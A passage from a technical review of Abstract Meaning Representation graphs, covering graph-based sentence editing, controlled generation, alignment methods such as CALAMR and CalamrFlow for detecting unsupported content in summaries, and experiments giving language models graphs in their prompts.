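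Their manual checks have the same weakness as the earlier ones. Of 200 accepted pairs from each of three collections, 99% to 100% were valid and 96% to 98% were grammatical. In one pair that they defend as valid, the original sentence described an effect caused by tidal forces between two galaxies' dark matter. After the role swap, the effects were "caused by the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". The new sentence is clearly not a paraphrase, so the pair is acceptable for testing an embedding model, but the swap fails as a controlled edit.

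ALEE's method for longer texts is more directly useful for control. The program splits a paragraph into sentences, edits one, and checks it against the original. It then puts the edited sentence into the paragraph and checks the whole paragraph. If either check finds no change in meaning, the program restores the original sentence and tries the next one. Only one sentence passes through the parser and generator, so the others stay unchanged. An editor making a specific correction would not want the program to move on to another sentence, but could use the same method to keep the rest of the text intact.

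### Checking the rest of the sentence

The edited graph specifies precisely what the new sentence should mean, so a program could parse the new sentence and compare the result with the edited graph. This would apply the round-trip test to an edit. Unlike a filter that only looks for a contradiction, this check would have a good chance of catching Klanau, but parser errors would cause false alarms.

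*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a similar check for edited reviews, where an edit should reverse the opinion of one aspect of a product and leave the rest alone. It parses the original and the edited sentence, sets aside the part of each graph that was supposed to change, and compares the remaining edges E and E′:

preservation = |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

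Suppose the edit to the nurse sentence is to delete the minus sign. The three role edges should then stay the same. If an edge counts as shared only when its label and both its concepts match, and "at noon" adds one edge, the scores are:

| New sentence | Edges shared | Edges in either graph | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse gave the patient the drug | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The nurse gave the patient the drug at noon | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
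| The patient gave the nurse the drug | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| The nurse did not give the patient the drug | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The last row gets a perfect score although the generator did not apply the edit, so a program also has to check that the minus sign is gone. The two checks cover both conditions of the one-edge test.

A similarity score from an embedding model would be a poor substitute. Li and colleagues tested 29 such models and found that a negated sentence scored at least as close to the original as a real paraphrase did in 29% of cases. The figure was 31% for antonyms, 21% for role swaps, and about 10% for deletions and hypernyms. Michail and colleagues compared English sentences with translations in more than 275 languages and found a different order, with negation the easiest change to detect. In both studies, the scores often failed to reflect a reversal in meaning that matters to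 a reader. This weakness is more certain than the order, because the studies used different sentences and filters.

### Changing the wording and keeping the content

An editor may be satisfied with what a sentence means but want it in the passive or the past tense. Plain AMR has nowhere to put such a request. The tags that Lee and colleagues attached to individual nodes in 2022 provide a place for it. In their format, a request for a passive nurse sentence would look like this:

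```
( give :passive :polarity - :ARG0 ( nurse ) :ARG1 ( drug ) :ARG2 ( patient ) )
```

Their format leaves out variables, so when a graph has two different nurses, it is unclear which one a later "nurse" refers to.

Lee and colleagues produced the tags for their training sentences automatically. A grammar-analysis program labelled each verb in the original sentence as active or passive and identified its tense. Another program then added the labels to the node with the same verb, leaving nodes without a match untagged. Tags for people were harder because they would have required working out who each pronoun referred to, so the team used only sentences with at most one person and one kind of pronoun. Control over "she" and "he" was almost perfect in their tests, but they never tested it on sentences like "The nurse told the patient that she could leave", where an editor would need it most.

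The F1 of 0.498 for flipped voice tags is closer to the best possible result than a comparison with the 0.784 for tense suggests. Lee and colleagues examined 50 sentences by hand and found that 12 had a main verb that could not change voice. Another 6 would have become awkward, as in "glasses were clinked by them", and 10 more would have needed restructuring. By this count, a perfect generator could have changed the voice in 76% of the sentences, or 64% excluding the awkward ones, or 44% also excluding those that needed restructuring. The comparison is rough because F1 does not measure the share of sentences changed.

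The tagged models were trained on a parser's graphs, but they also worked on gold graphs in a test of about 800 sentences.

| Model and tags, gold graphs | Original tags | Flipped tags |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, no tags | 0.630 | 0.086 |
| Voice tags | 0.909 | 0.516 |
| Voice, with all three kinds of tag | 0.979 | 0.581 |
| Tense, no tags | 0.448 | 0.196 |
| Tense tags | 0.961 | 0.806 |

Training with tense and person tags as well as voice tags improved control over voice, but the flipped tense score on gold graphs fell to 0.736 when training used all three kinds.

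The scores miss some failures because they count a verb only if it reappears in the new sentence in some form. A generator that replaced "give" with "administer" would lose no marks for ignoring the tag. At least 80% of the labelled words did reappear. The labelling program also made mistakes, finding 89% of the passive verbs in one collection with labels checked by people and only 47% in another.

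A generator can follow a tag and still get a fact wrong. One graph described an interactive map that updates every 10 minutes. The model with tense tags used the requested tense but wrote "every 15 minutes". The model without tags made the same factual error. In a patient's chart, such an error could change the interval between doses. Text generated with tags therefore needs the same content checks as any other generated text.

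These experiments are now four years old, and current language models can rewrite a sentence in the passive on request. The design is still useful because the tag's location can make one verb in a long sentence passive and leave the others active, without anyone describing which verb is meant.

### Style, syntax and translation

Other systems also convert text to a graph and back, but they make no edits that change meaning and rely instead on what AMR leaves out.

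*T-STAR* (Jangra, Nema and Raghuveer, 2022) is a system for rewriting sentences in another style, such as that of Shakespeare or the Bible, without training on pairs of matching sentences. A parser turns a sentence in any style into a graph, and a separate generator for each style learns to reconstruct sentences in that style from their graphs. To turn Bible verse into casual conversation, the system parses the verse and passes the graph to the conversation generator. Four styles therefore need only four generators, rather than one for each of the twelve possible directions of transfer.

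The parser was the weak point at first because it had been trained on the ordinary English of AMR 3.0. It treated old spellings such as "shew" as separate concepts and misparsed some sentences altogether. Jangra and colleagues used an existing style-transfer model to rewrite AMR 3.0 sentences in each style, removed those whose meaning had changed too much, and paired the rest with the original graphs. They then trained the parser on both the original and rewritten sentences.

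T-STAR preserved content 15.2% better on average than the best earlier systems, but its output had the right style about 3% less often. In 90,000 human ratings, it produced up to 50% fewer hallucinations. Its intermediate graph holds most of the content and little of the sentence structure, and a person can inspect it when the output is wrong. Some style remains in the graph because AMR keeps most differences in vocabulary. To address this, a later system that Wein and Opitz describe also replaces concepts in the graph with ones that suit the new style.

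*Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) describes AMRPG, a system that controls the grammar of a whole sentence. AMRPG converts the AMR graph and a syntax tree without its words into two separate sets of numbers, and learns to reconstruct the sentence from them. To paraphrase, the user supplies a different tree. Given "The dog chased the cat on the street" and a tree for a passive sentence, an earlier system called SynPG wrote that the dog was chased by the cat. SynPG represented the meaning as an unordered collection of words, which doesn't indicate who did the chasing. AMRPG wrote "The cat was chased by a dog in the street", which keeps the roles right but changes "the dog" to "a dog", probably because AMR has no articles.

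On the main test set, AMRPG scored 39.1 BLEU against the reference paraphrases, compared with 32.2 for SynPG. When Huang and colleagues replaced the graph encoder with one that read the plain sentence, the score fell to 22.8. AMRPG's advantage was more in content than in grammar, and on two of the three other test sets SynPG matched the requested syntax slightly more often. AMRPG also loses much of the graph's value for inspection, because its generator receives numbers instead of a plan that someone can read.

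Shira Wein and Nathan Schneider's 2024 method for reducing translationese works like Sentence Smith but leaves the graph unedited. The graph drops much of the sentence structure carried over from the source language, and the generator supplies a more usual English structure. According to Li and colleagues, this reduces translationese. The graph also drops tense and articles, so the smoother translation may be less exact.

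### Graph edits compared with prompts

An editor in late 2026 would more likely ask a language model to make the change. Li and colleagues present Sentence Smith as more controllable than prompting but did not test the two side by side.

A graph edit has an exact location. Take the longer sentence "The doctor said that the nurse gave the patient the drug." A request to negate it has at least two reasonable results:

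- Minus sign on say-01: The doctor did not say that the nurse gave the patient the drug.
- Minus sign on give-01: The doctor said that the nurse did not give the patient the drug.

An editor working on the graph has to choose, and records the choice by adding one triple. A program can apply the same rule to thousands of graphs, and a reviewer can list every edit without reading the sentences. A careful prompt can make the same distinction in words, but someone would still have to check whether the model followed it.

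The main drawback is that the generator has to rewrite the whole sentence without access to the original wording, which is how a town's name, a museum and several tenses changed in the examples above. A language model working on the original text can copy everything that should stay the same. Running costs are a smaller consideration. Li and colleagues point out that their method needs only small neural networks, but an organisation that already uses a language model would also have to maintain a parser, a generator and a set of rules.

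Prompted edits can also change more than necessary. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini inserted errors of reasoning into research papers. Three researchers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the argument as intended and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal, so about one in five changed more than it needed to. Sentence Smith's annotators were not asked whether edits were minimal, so there is no matching figure for graph edits. Changing an argument in a long paper is also harder than negating a verb, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models.

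Developers who rely on prompts now surround them with checks. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* describes a recent example.

In that 2026 paper, the edits alter a cue that a model might be using as a shortcut, such as a person's gender. The editor is told to change nothing else, not even awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet then judges each rewrite, and five automatic checks follow. One requires the new text to have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the old one, which is 7 to 11 words for the nine-word nurse sentence. "The nurse gave the patient the drug at noon" has nine, so it would pass the length check despite the invented time, and the judge would have to catch the error. Comparing the graphs would show the judge the extra edge.

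The closest thing to a direct comparison is on a different task, sentence simplification. *Semantic Graphs for Syntactic Simplification* (2024) reports that a system using AMR to break complex sentences into simpler ones did about as well as language models on both simplicity and meaning preservation. The comparison is limited because the language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, are now very old, and because simplification is not meant to change the meaning.

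Nobody seems to have published a comparison of graph editing with a recent language model on the same sentences and the same intended changes. A fair comparison would include every output, not just those that passed a filter, and would ask annotators separately whether the intended change was made and whether anything else changed. A leading model would very probably write more fluently and preserve names and tenses better. It is less clear which method would more reliably place negations and assign roles correctly when the resulting sentence is implausible, such as one in which a patient gives a nurse a drug.

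## Checking output against a source by aligning graphs

A summary can follow its plan and read well but still contain content that the patient's chart does not support. To find it, a program can convert the chart and the summary into graphs, match the nodes that express the same content, and report anything in the summary's graph that has no match in the chart's.

```
chart   --> parser --> sentence graphs --> document graph --+

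+--> alignment --> unsupported parts
summary --> parser --> sentence graphs --> document graph --+
```

Graph alignment, the pairing step, is hard because a word in the summary usually has several possible matches in the chart. Even the correct match doesn't guarantee that the chart supports the whole statement.

### Supported or true

Suppose the nurse gave the drug but recorded the dose as missed. The summary sentence "The nurse did not give the patient the drug" would be false even though the chart supports it, and the opposite sentence would be true but unsupported. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) uses the common terms for these errors. The first is a factuality error because it conflicts with the real world, and the second is a faithfulness error because it conflicts with the source the model received. Graph alignment can find only faithfulness errors because it compares the output only with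 the source. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) points out that this is enough for checking a summary. An answer to an open question has to be compared with a correct answer from elsewhere.

A news summary can be true without being supported by its article. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFact*, built a detector of unsupported summaries and examined 50 that it had wrongly accepted. In 14 of them the problem was information that wasn't in the article, and in 8 of those 14 the information was true. One summary called the rugby player Martyn Williams a former captain of Wales, which the article didn't mention but a Wikipedia search confirmed. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the detector relied on what its underlying language model had learned in pretraining.

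A correct but unsupported title does little harm in a sports report. An unsupported diagnosis in a discharge summary is more serious, even if the model guessed correctly, because a doctor may need to find the entry behind it and no such entry exists.

### Joining sentence graphs

An AMR graph covers one sentence, but the support for a summary sentence is often spread over several. Landes and Di Eugenio give an example in *CALAMR*. The source is "I saw Joe's dog, which was running in the garden" followed by "The dog was chasing a cat", and the summary is "Joe's dog was chasing a cat in the garden." The owner comes from the first source sentence and the chase from the second, so a program has to recognise that both sentences are about the same dog.

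One way to build the document graph is to merge nodes that have the same concept. This works for Joe's dog, but if a chart records that the day nurse gave the drug and the night nurse did not, merging the two nurses and the two acts of giving would produce a single event that both did and did not happen. CALAMR instead keeps the two dogs as separate nodes and adds a coreference link between them, which preserves each sentence's graph. But if the program that finds these links makes a mistake, the summary may appear to be supported by a statement about somebody else.

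With the source joined up, every concept in the dog summary has a partner. Its relations are another matter:

| Relation in the summary | Support in the source |
|---|---|
| the dog does the chasing | second sentence |
| the cat is what it chases | second sentence |
| the dog belongs to Joe | first sentence, through the coreference link |
| the chase takes place in the garden | none, since the garden is where the dog was running |

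A strict checker should flag the last relation, even though most readers would accept the summary because the chase probably did take place in the garden. If a nurse met a patient in the corridor and later gave the patient a drug, a summary that placed the second event in the corridor would have the same fault, which might matter to the hospital.

The nurse sentence shows what a check of nodes alone would miss. Suppose the chart contains "The nurse did not give the patient the drug", the parser makes no mistakes, and "at noon" adds one node and one edge:

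| Summary sentence | Its nodes with a partner | Its edges with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse did not give the patient the drug at noon | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| The patient did not give the nurse the drug | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| The nurse gave the patient the drug | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The check detects the invented time whether or not it compares edges, but it detects the swapped roles only if it does. Neither count detects the lost negation, because the unmatched minus sign is in the chart's graph, where a short summary leaves most nodes unmatched anyway. To detect it, a program has to compare the polarity edges of matched events separately, as in the round-trip test.

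### How CALAMR chooses partners

CALAMR (Component ALignment for Abstract Meaning Representation) dates from 2024 and was originally used to compare summaries with their sources. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (Landes, Herur and colleagues, 2026) sets out CALAMR's formulas and adapts the method to check any response against a reference text.

CALAMR first gives every node an embedding, built from vectors produced by a pretrained sentence encoder. For a verb concept such as give-01, it adds the vectors for the words in the sentence that express the concept, for its PropBank entry, and for each of its roles and the nodes that fill them. It then mixes in the embeddings of nearby nodes, so "drug" in a sentence about a missed dose gets a somewhat different embedding from "drug" in a list of allergies.

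The similarity c of two nodes is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, raised to a power that the developers can adjust. A formula turns the similarity into a capacity C, which limits how strongly the two nodes can be connected:

σ(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − c)) − 0.5

C = min(1, max(0, c + σ(c)))

| Similarity c | Adjustment σ(c) | Capacity C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | 0.75 |
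| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The adjustment raises the values of good matches and lowers those of poor ones, but it removes only the very worst. If the embeddings of "nurse" and "doctor" had a similarity of 0.7, a summary that named the wrong one would still get a capacity of 0.75. Malin and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of embeddings, which can be close because two words share a subject, even when the words express different facts.

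The capacity between two words also depends on the sentences they appear in. CALAMR multiplies it by γ · Cₛ + (1 − γ), where Cₛ is the capacity between the two sentences and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and the sentence capacity is 0.2, the factor is 0.6, so a perfect match between two words in unrelated sentences drops from 1.0 to 0.6.

The roles contribute less than one might hope. In the embedding of give-01, the part that comes from its roles is a weighted sum. Writing each participant and each role description for its vector, and w, a and b for fixed weights, the sum is

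w · [ a · (nurse + drug + patient) + b · (ARG0 + ARG1 + ARG2) ]

Addition ignores order, so this expression stays the same if the nurse and the patient swap roles. The sentence encoder may capture some difference from the word order, but the numbered roles don't help distinguish the two sentences here.

### Maximum flow

Similarity alone would leave too many possible links, since a common word like "patient" can match dozens of nodes in a chart. CALAMR reduces their number by treating the joined graphs as a network of pipes. Each edge has a limited capacity, and whatever flows into a node must flow out. An algorithm then finds the largest total flow from an added starting node to an added end node. Landes and Di Eugenio trace the idea to a 1930 study of Soviet railway planning and to Ford and Fulkerson's 1962 work on network flows.

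The flow through a link depends on everything it connects to. Suppose a link with a capacity of 1.0 joins "drug" in the summary to "drug" in an unrelated note, but the only route from that part of the note to the rest of the network has a capacity of 0.1. No more than 0.1 can then flow through the link, however alike the two words are. CALAMR removes links with little flow, reruns the algorithm, and repeats both steps until the flow stops changing.

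Landes and Di Eugenio tested the result on news reports with human-made graphs, pairing each summary with its own source and then with a wrong one.

| Pairing | Summary nodes aligned | Source nodes aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct source | 86.6% | 43.2% |
| Wrong source | 35.1% | 14.6% |

The gap is large enough to tell whether a summary belongs to a document, but alignment is less reliable for checking a single statement. The lower row shows that more than a third of a summary's nodes aligned with nodes in a document it wasn't about. Even in the correct pairings, 13.4% of the summary's nodes were unaligned, although people had written both the summaries and the graphs. Treating every unaligned node as unsupported content would therefore raise many false alarms.

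### CalamrFlow

Landes, Herur and colleagues train a graph neural network, CalamrFlow, to recognize well-supported alignments. It takes the two document graphs and the links between them, and outputs the probability that the response contains unsupported content. Each layer updates every node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, giving strong links more weight than weak ones. After three layers, the network combines all the node vectors into one and classifies it.

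Three layers are enough, in principle, to detect a lost negation. The minus sign in the chart's graph is one edge away from the giving event, which is linked to the giving event in the summary's graph, so information about the minus sign can reach the summary's event in two steps. Swapped roles are harder to detect because the network's input, as Landes and colleagues describe it, does not include edge labels such as ARG0. Each node enters the network as 771 numbers, of which 768 encode its text and the other three encode its type, whether it belongs to the reference or the response, and whether it is a concept. If a summary swaps the nurse and patient, its graph still has the same nodes with the same connections, so the network would have to detect the swap through the encoded text of the sentence.

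They trained and tested a separate model on each of four datasets, using 70% of the items for training and 15% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits or starting points. HaluEval covers general topics, MedHallu and PubMedQA cover medicine, and HDM-Bench is for checking answers against a passage. The fourth column below gives the F1 of a program that labels every item unsupported, which follows from the class sizes.

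| Dataset | Test items | Unsupported items | F1 for calling everything unsupported | CalamrFlow's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 2,988 | 51.5% | 68.0 | 94.8 |
| MedHallu | 2,808 | 49.4% | 66.2 | 89.2 |
| PubMedQA | 124 | 38.7% | 55.8 | 71.0 |
| HDM-Bench | 104 | 76.0% | 86.3 | 85.0 |

CalamrFlow clearly learned something on the two large datasets, but on HDM-Bench it did worse than a program that ignores its input. Its precision of 76.2% and recall of 96.1% imply that it flagged about 76 of the 79 unsupported answers, but also 23 or 24 of the 25 supported ones. The area under the curve is the chance that a detector gives a random unsupported answer a higher score than a random supported one. CalamrFlow's was 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

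Landes and colleagues nevertheless count their result on HDM-Bench as an 11.4-point improvement over HDM-2, a specialised detector with a published F1 of 73.6. Their score and HDM-2's probably measure different things. The F1 of a single class must lie between its precision and its recall, but HDM-2's F1 is below both its precision (74.8) and its recall (74.4), so it looks like an average over classes or subsets.

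The comparison with language models is fairer on MedHallu, where GPT-4o scored 87.7, 1.5 points behind CalamrFlow. But CalamrFlow had trained on other items from the same dataset. If the unsupported answers in a dataset tend to be longer or more specific than the supported ones, a detector trained on it can learn to rely on those differences, which would be useless on real hospital text. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and the only language model listed for HaluEval is the older GPT-3.5, with an accuracy of 76.8% against CalamrFlow's 94.9%. A more informative test would train an ordinary text classifier on the same items and evaluate both detectors on a dataset that neither had trained on.

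On MedHallu, CalamrFlow caught 91.1% of unsupported answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of supported ones. If it had the same rates on real hospital summaries, and 50 of every 1,000 statements in them were unsupported, it would correctly flag about 46 statements and wrongly flag about 122. Nearly three quarters of its warnings would then be wrong.

To test whether the detector uses the alignment or just reads the text stored in the nodes, Landes and colleagues removed growing shares of the edges from finished graphs, and F1 fell. When they rewired edges to different nodes and kept the number of edges the same, F1 fell less but consistently. The network evidently depends on the edges, but this doesn't establish that it needs them, since a network trained on intact graphs will often do worse on damaged ones, whatever the damage. Their other experiment, with what they call controlled graph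 reconstruction, was less clear. F1 went up and down as they altered more edges, and they concede that some altered graphs could partly make up for the lost structure.

### Reading the verdict

Landes and colleagues recommend the method for uses where people must be able to audit the result, because an inspector can look for missing, weak or misplaced links in the graph. But the graph doesn't explain CalamrFlow's verdict, which is a single probability computed from the graph through three layers of arithmetic on long vectors. If an inspector finds an unaligned "at noon" in a flagged summary, the invented time may be the reason for the flag, or something else may have caused it.

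An inspector could adapt the one-edge test for content plans to check whether the missing time affected the verdict. The inspector would add the time to the chart's graph, link it to the summary's "noon", and run the network again. If the verdict changes to "supported", the missing time mattered; if it doesn't, the obvious explanation was wrong. The published experiments altered edges in bulk across whole test sets, so they measure the detector's average sensitivity but don't explain why it flagged any particular answer.

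In 2022, Leonardo Ribeiro's team parsed both the document and the summary and trained a classifier to identify the wrong edges in the summary's graph, according to Qiu and colleagues. When an edge is flagged, an inspector at least knows which relation to look up in the chart. The drawback was that the training data needed human labels.

The easiest method to understand is a rule, such as listing every summary edge that has no match in the source graph. Its mistakes are easy to trace to the parser, the coreference links or the similarity scores. However, the rule passes on all of those errors, while a trained network can learn to discount some of them.

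### Discharge summaries made of copied sentences

CALAMR's developers have also used it to produce text. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary from the notes staff made during the stay, which can number more than a thousand. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) and *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describe a system that produces these summaries automatically without writing any new sentences.

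The system learns from past patients whose doctors wrote a summary. It joins each patient's notes into one graph, with levels for the type of note, the section and the paragraph. It then aligns this graph with the graph of the doctor's summary. For each sentence in the notes, it adds up the flow to each summary sentence and picks the strongest match. The note sentence is labeled with the summary section that contains its match, such as "Hospital course". Sentences without a match are labeled "no section". A small neural network learns to predict these labels from the notes alone. For a new patient, the system copies each sentence into its predicted section, or discards it if the predicted label is "no section".

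Clinical notes are hard to parse. Clinical reviewers found nine graphs from each of two parsers tuned on biomedical text inadequate, so the team switched to a parser made for clinical notes. Size was also an obstacle, and the team aligned 3,520 of 11,957 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records.

Nobody checked the alignments by hand, though the example in both papers gives some reason to do so. The system matched "Pre-cardiac catheterization assessment" in the notes with a summary sentence about coronary artery disease and an earlier bypass operation. Both concern the heart, and a flow of 0.905 through that concept connected them. A reader who followed the link to check the bypass operation would find a related phrase that doesn't mention one and so provides no evidence for the statement.

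This problem largely disappears in the finished summaries, because each sentence is copied and its origin is known without alignment. A clinical informatics fellow and a fourth-year medical student rated 133 summaries from MIMIC-III and five from the University of Illinois hospital from 1 to 5.

| Question | MIMIC-III | University of Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| How correct is the content? | 5 | 5 |
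| How readable is it? | 3.05 | 2.4 |
| How complete is it? | 1 | 1.6 |
| How well is it divided into sections? | 1 | 1.6 |
| Do you prefer the generated summary? | 1 | 1 |

The perfect score for correctness is expected from copying, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, and it covers only what the summary contains. The MIMIC-III summaries averaged 1 for completeness, the lowest possible mark, so essentially every summary got a 1. The raters never preferred the generated version.

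The training labels partly explain why so much is missing. About 86% of the MIMIC-III note sentences had no match, so the network learned to favor discarding sentences. It predicted the correct label for 89.5% of test sentences, but always answering "no section" would have been right for 85.6%. Its F1 score, averaged equally over all labels, was only 20.4 out of 100.

In one published example, a 47-year-old man came in with signs of a stroke and left before staff had finished examining him. The doctor's summary includes his diagnosis, the consultants' advice to order a heart scan, and a note that he left against medical advice. The generated summary begins its history of the illness with a copied page header that includes a time stamp, the names of an editor and a cosigner, and, in the middle, the fact that he left. It gives a level of 0.77 for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage,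 while the doctor's summary gives 0.77 and 0.62, apparently two successive readings. The copied figure is correct, but a reader wouldn't learn that the level had fallen.

A language model could solve most of these problems by rewriting the text to drop the header, combine the two readings and put the diagnosis first. But it could also add a third reading that isn't in the notes, so someone would again have to check the text against them. Landes and colleagues leave rewriting from aligned graphs to future work.

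### Training a checker on edited graphs

AMRFact, whose detector accepted the sentence about Martyn Williams, uses graphs to create training data. Training a checker requires examples of unsupported summaries, which people are slow to write. Qiu and colleagues parsed accurate summary sentences from news articles into graphs, edited the graphs to introduce errors, and generated new sentences from them. They then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell the original summaries from the altered ones when given the article.

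The edits imitate five kinds of error that summarisers often make. One example starts with an accurate sentence about the tennis player Martina Hingis, who had served a two-year ban after a positive drug test. An edit could change what happened, who was involved, or the time or place. It could also put the ban before the test or add a detail that the article lacked. Another edit strengthened a claim by deleting one node, so that a sentence in which Donald Trump was considering firing the special counsel Robert Mueller became one in which he would fire him.

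A filter then discarded new sentences that followed from the original, since they contained no error, and those that differed too much from the article. Unlike Sentence Smith's filter, it did not require a contradiction. This suits a checker, which should also reject claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Qiu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported summaries and is 50% for guessing. They also applied their filter to the training data of two earlier methods.

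| Training errors made by | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AMRFact, editing graphs | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| FactCC, replacing words by rule | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Falsesum, with a model filling in gaps | 52.6% | 56.0% |

The filter helped more than the graphs did. It added 7.1 points to AMRFact and 8.4 to FactCC. The remaining gap between the two is 2.4 points, and each method's score on either half of the test is uncertain by about two points. The graph edits were, however, better at producing rare errors. Mistakes in the order or cause of events made up only 3.7% of the training examples, but removing them lowered accuracy to 63.4%, the largest drop for any error type. Qiu and colleagues found only five such errors in 1,000 of Falsesum's sentences.

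GPT-4 Turbo with a careful prompt scored 67.9%, almost the same as AMRFact. Later models would probably do better, so the exact ranking is mainly of historical interest. AMRFact used graphs only to make its training data. The finished checker takes the article and summary as plain text, so an inspector has no graph to look at.

These experiments all used English. In 2024, Michael Regan, Shira Wein and colleagues published MASSIVE-AMR, a multilingual collection of AMR graphs, with baseline results for detecting hallucinations. Researchers can use it to test graph-based checks in other languages.

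### Graphs, triples or plain sentences

Instead of AMR, a checker can break a summary into simple triples of subject, relation and object, such as (nurse, gave, drug), and look for each one in the source. Landes, Herur and colleagues mention two such systems. RefChecker extracts claims as triples and verifies them against a reference text, and GraphEval represents information as the triples of a knowledge graph. A checker can also use short plain-language claims, which a language model or a person compares with the source.

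The choice matters most for events with three participants. Suppose the chart records that the nurse gave Mr Hall the drug and the doctor gave Mr Brown the drug. The summary wrongly reads "The nurse gave Mr Brown the drug".

| Unit of checking | What the checker looks for | Found in the chart? |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | (nurse, gave, drug) and (Mr Brown, received, drug) | yes, both |
| AMR event | one giving with the nurse as ARG0, the drug as ARG1 and Mr Brown as ARG2 | no |
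| Plain-language claim | "The nurse gave Mr Brown the drug" | no |

Each triple is correct by itself, but the facts come from different events. An extractor can avoid this by using "gave Mr Brown" as the relation, but this hides one participant inside a phrase. AMR handles this case well because it attaches all three participants to the same event node. However, the false sentence still passes if the program merges the chart's two giving events into one node or accepts each edge separately.

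Malin and colleagues list further weaknesses of each approach. Triple extraction can miss complicated statements and anything the text only implies. AMR can reveal omissions and misrepresented relations as well as additions, but building and comparing the graphs takes a lot of computation, and parsers fail on ambiguous or complex language. The graphs can also differ slightly when the output is faithful to the source, so a comparison would wrongly flag "He was not present" if the source said "He was absent."

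Plain-language claims are the easiest for people to use. A doctor can judge "The nurse gave Mr Brown the drug" without knowing what ARG2 means, and the sentence keeps its tense, which an AMR graph loses. The comparison is less transparent, because it relies on a language model to determine whether the chart supports the claim, and the model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model that splits the summary into claims can also drop a condition or attach it to the wrong claim.

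Malin and colleagues reviewed summarisation, question answering and translation, and found that language models used as judges commonly agreed with people better than other measures did. CalamrFlow and AMRFact beat older language models only narrowly, which doesn't overturn this finding. A graph can add to a language model's judgement by showing exactly where to look, such as at the polarity edge of one event or the filler of one role. A program could turn each mismatch into a plain question for the language model, like "Who gave Mr Brown the drug?", and a doctor could check the answer in the chart.

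## Giving a language model the graph along with the text

AMR augmentation gives a model the graph as a side input and is meant to make its answers more accurate. A prompt for translating the nurse sentence, for example, would contain the instruction, the sentence, and the bracketed graph with its minus sign. The model could then get the recipient from the ARG2 edge instead of inferring it from the word order. Adding the graph often improved older and much smaller networks such as BERT, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it helps large language models.

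### Graphs in the prompt

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, tested five tasks without training any model. They compared a plain prompt with one that also contained a parser's graph of each sentence. These are the results for GPT-4, in its version of June 2023:

| Task | Plain prompt | Change with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS: do two similarly worded sentences mean the same? | 78.3 | −3.0 |
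| PubMed45: does a sentence report a given protein interaction? | 39.7 | −3.9 |
| WMT16: translate from English to German | 27.5 | −0.8 |
| Logic: name the fallacy in a text | 55.6 | −0.5 |
| SPIDER: turn a question into a database query | 43.8 | +0.6 |

The translation score is BLEU, the database query score is the task's official metric, and the rest are F1. Only the losses on PAWS and PubMed45 were statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and older GPT models also did worse on most tasks when given graphs.

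These averages are small, but the graph changed many individual answers. On PAWS, it corrected 16.5% of the answers and made 20.2% wrong. Adding the graph only where it helps could therefore improve results a lot. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict where it would help, but the best one found only about half of those cases, and the graph didn't help in three quarters of the cases it picked. Some of the changes are probably noise, since adding almost anything to a prompt changes some answers.

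One problem is that the graphs can represent idioms literally. In the graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans", a song is modified by a swan. This graph is almost the same as the one for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" and quite different from the one for "Her final performance disappointed her fans", so a model that relies on the graphs would pick the wrong paraphrase. On a set of such sentences, GPT-4's score fell by 6.6 points when it was given the graphs.

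Better parsing might not have helped much. On 131 sentences that had gold graphs, GPT-4 found names about equally well with the gold graphs and with a parser's, although the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Jin and colleagues also read 50 of GPT-4's PAWS answers step by step. GPT-4 listed what the two graphs had in common and where they differed with an F1 of 97%, but its final verdict agreed with its list only 80% of the time. The plain prompt asked for the answer without this comparison step, so the loss on PAWS may come partly from the changed procedure.

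An, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models*, also found that adding parsing results lowered performance. When they replaced the results with hints about semantics in the prompt, scores rose across various tasks. Where a graph does help, it may do so partly by directing the model's attention to meaning.

### Short passages and long dialogues

In *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025) tested three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B. Adding the graph lowered all three models' scores on questions about a short passage. Llama's F1 fell from 55 to 49 with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 59 to 52 with three.

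Llama's result was different when it summarized chat conversations. The scores below show how close its summaries were to human ones, measured as the percentage cosine similarity between their embeddings.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 76 |
| 3 | 78 | 79 |
| 5 | 78 | 79 |

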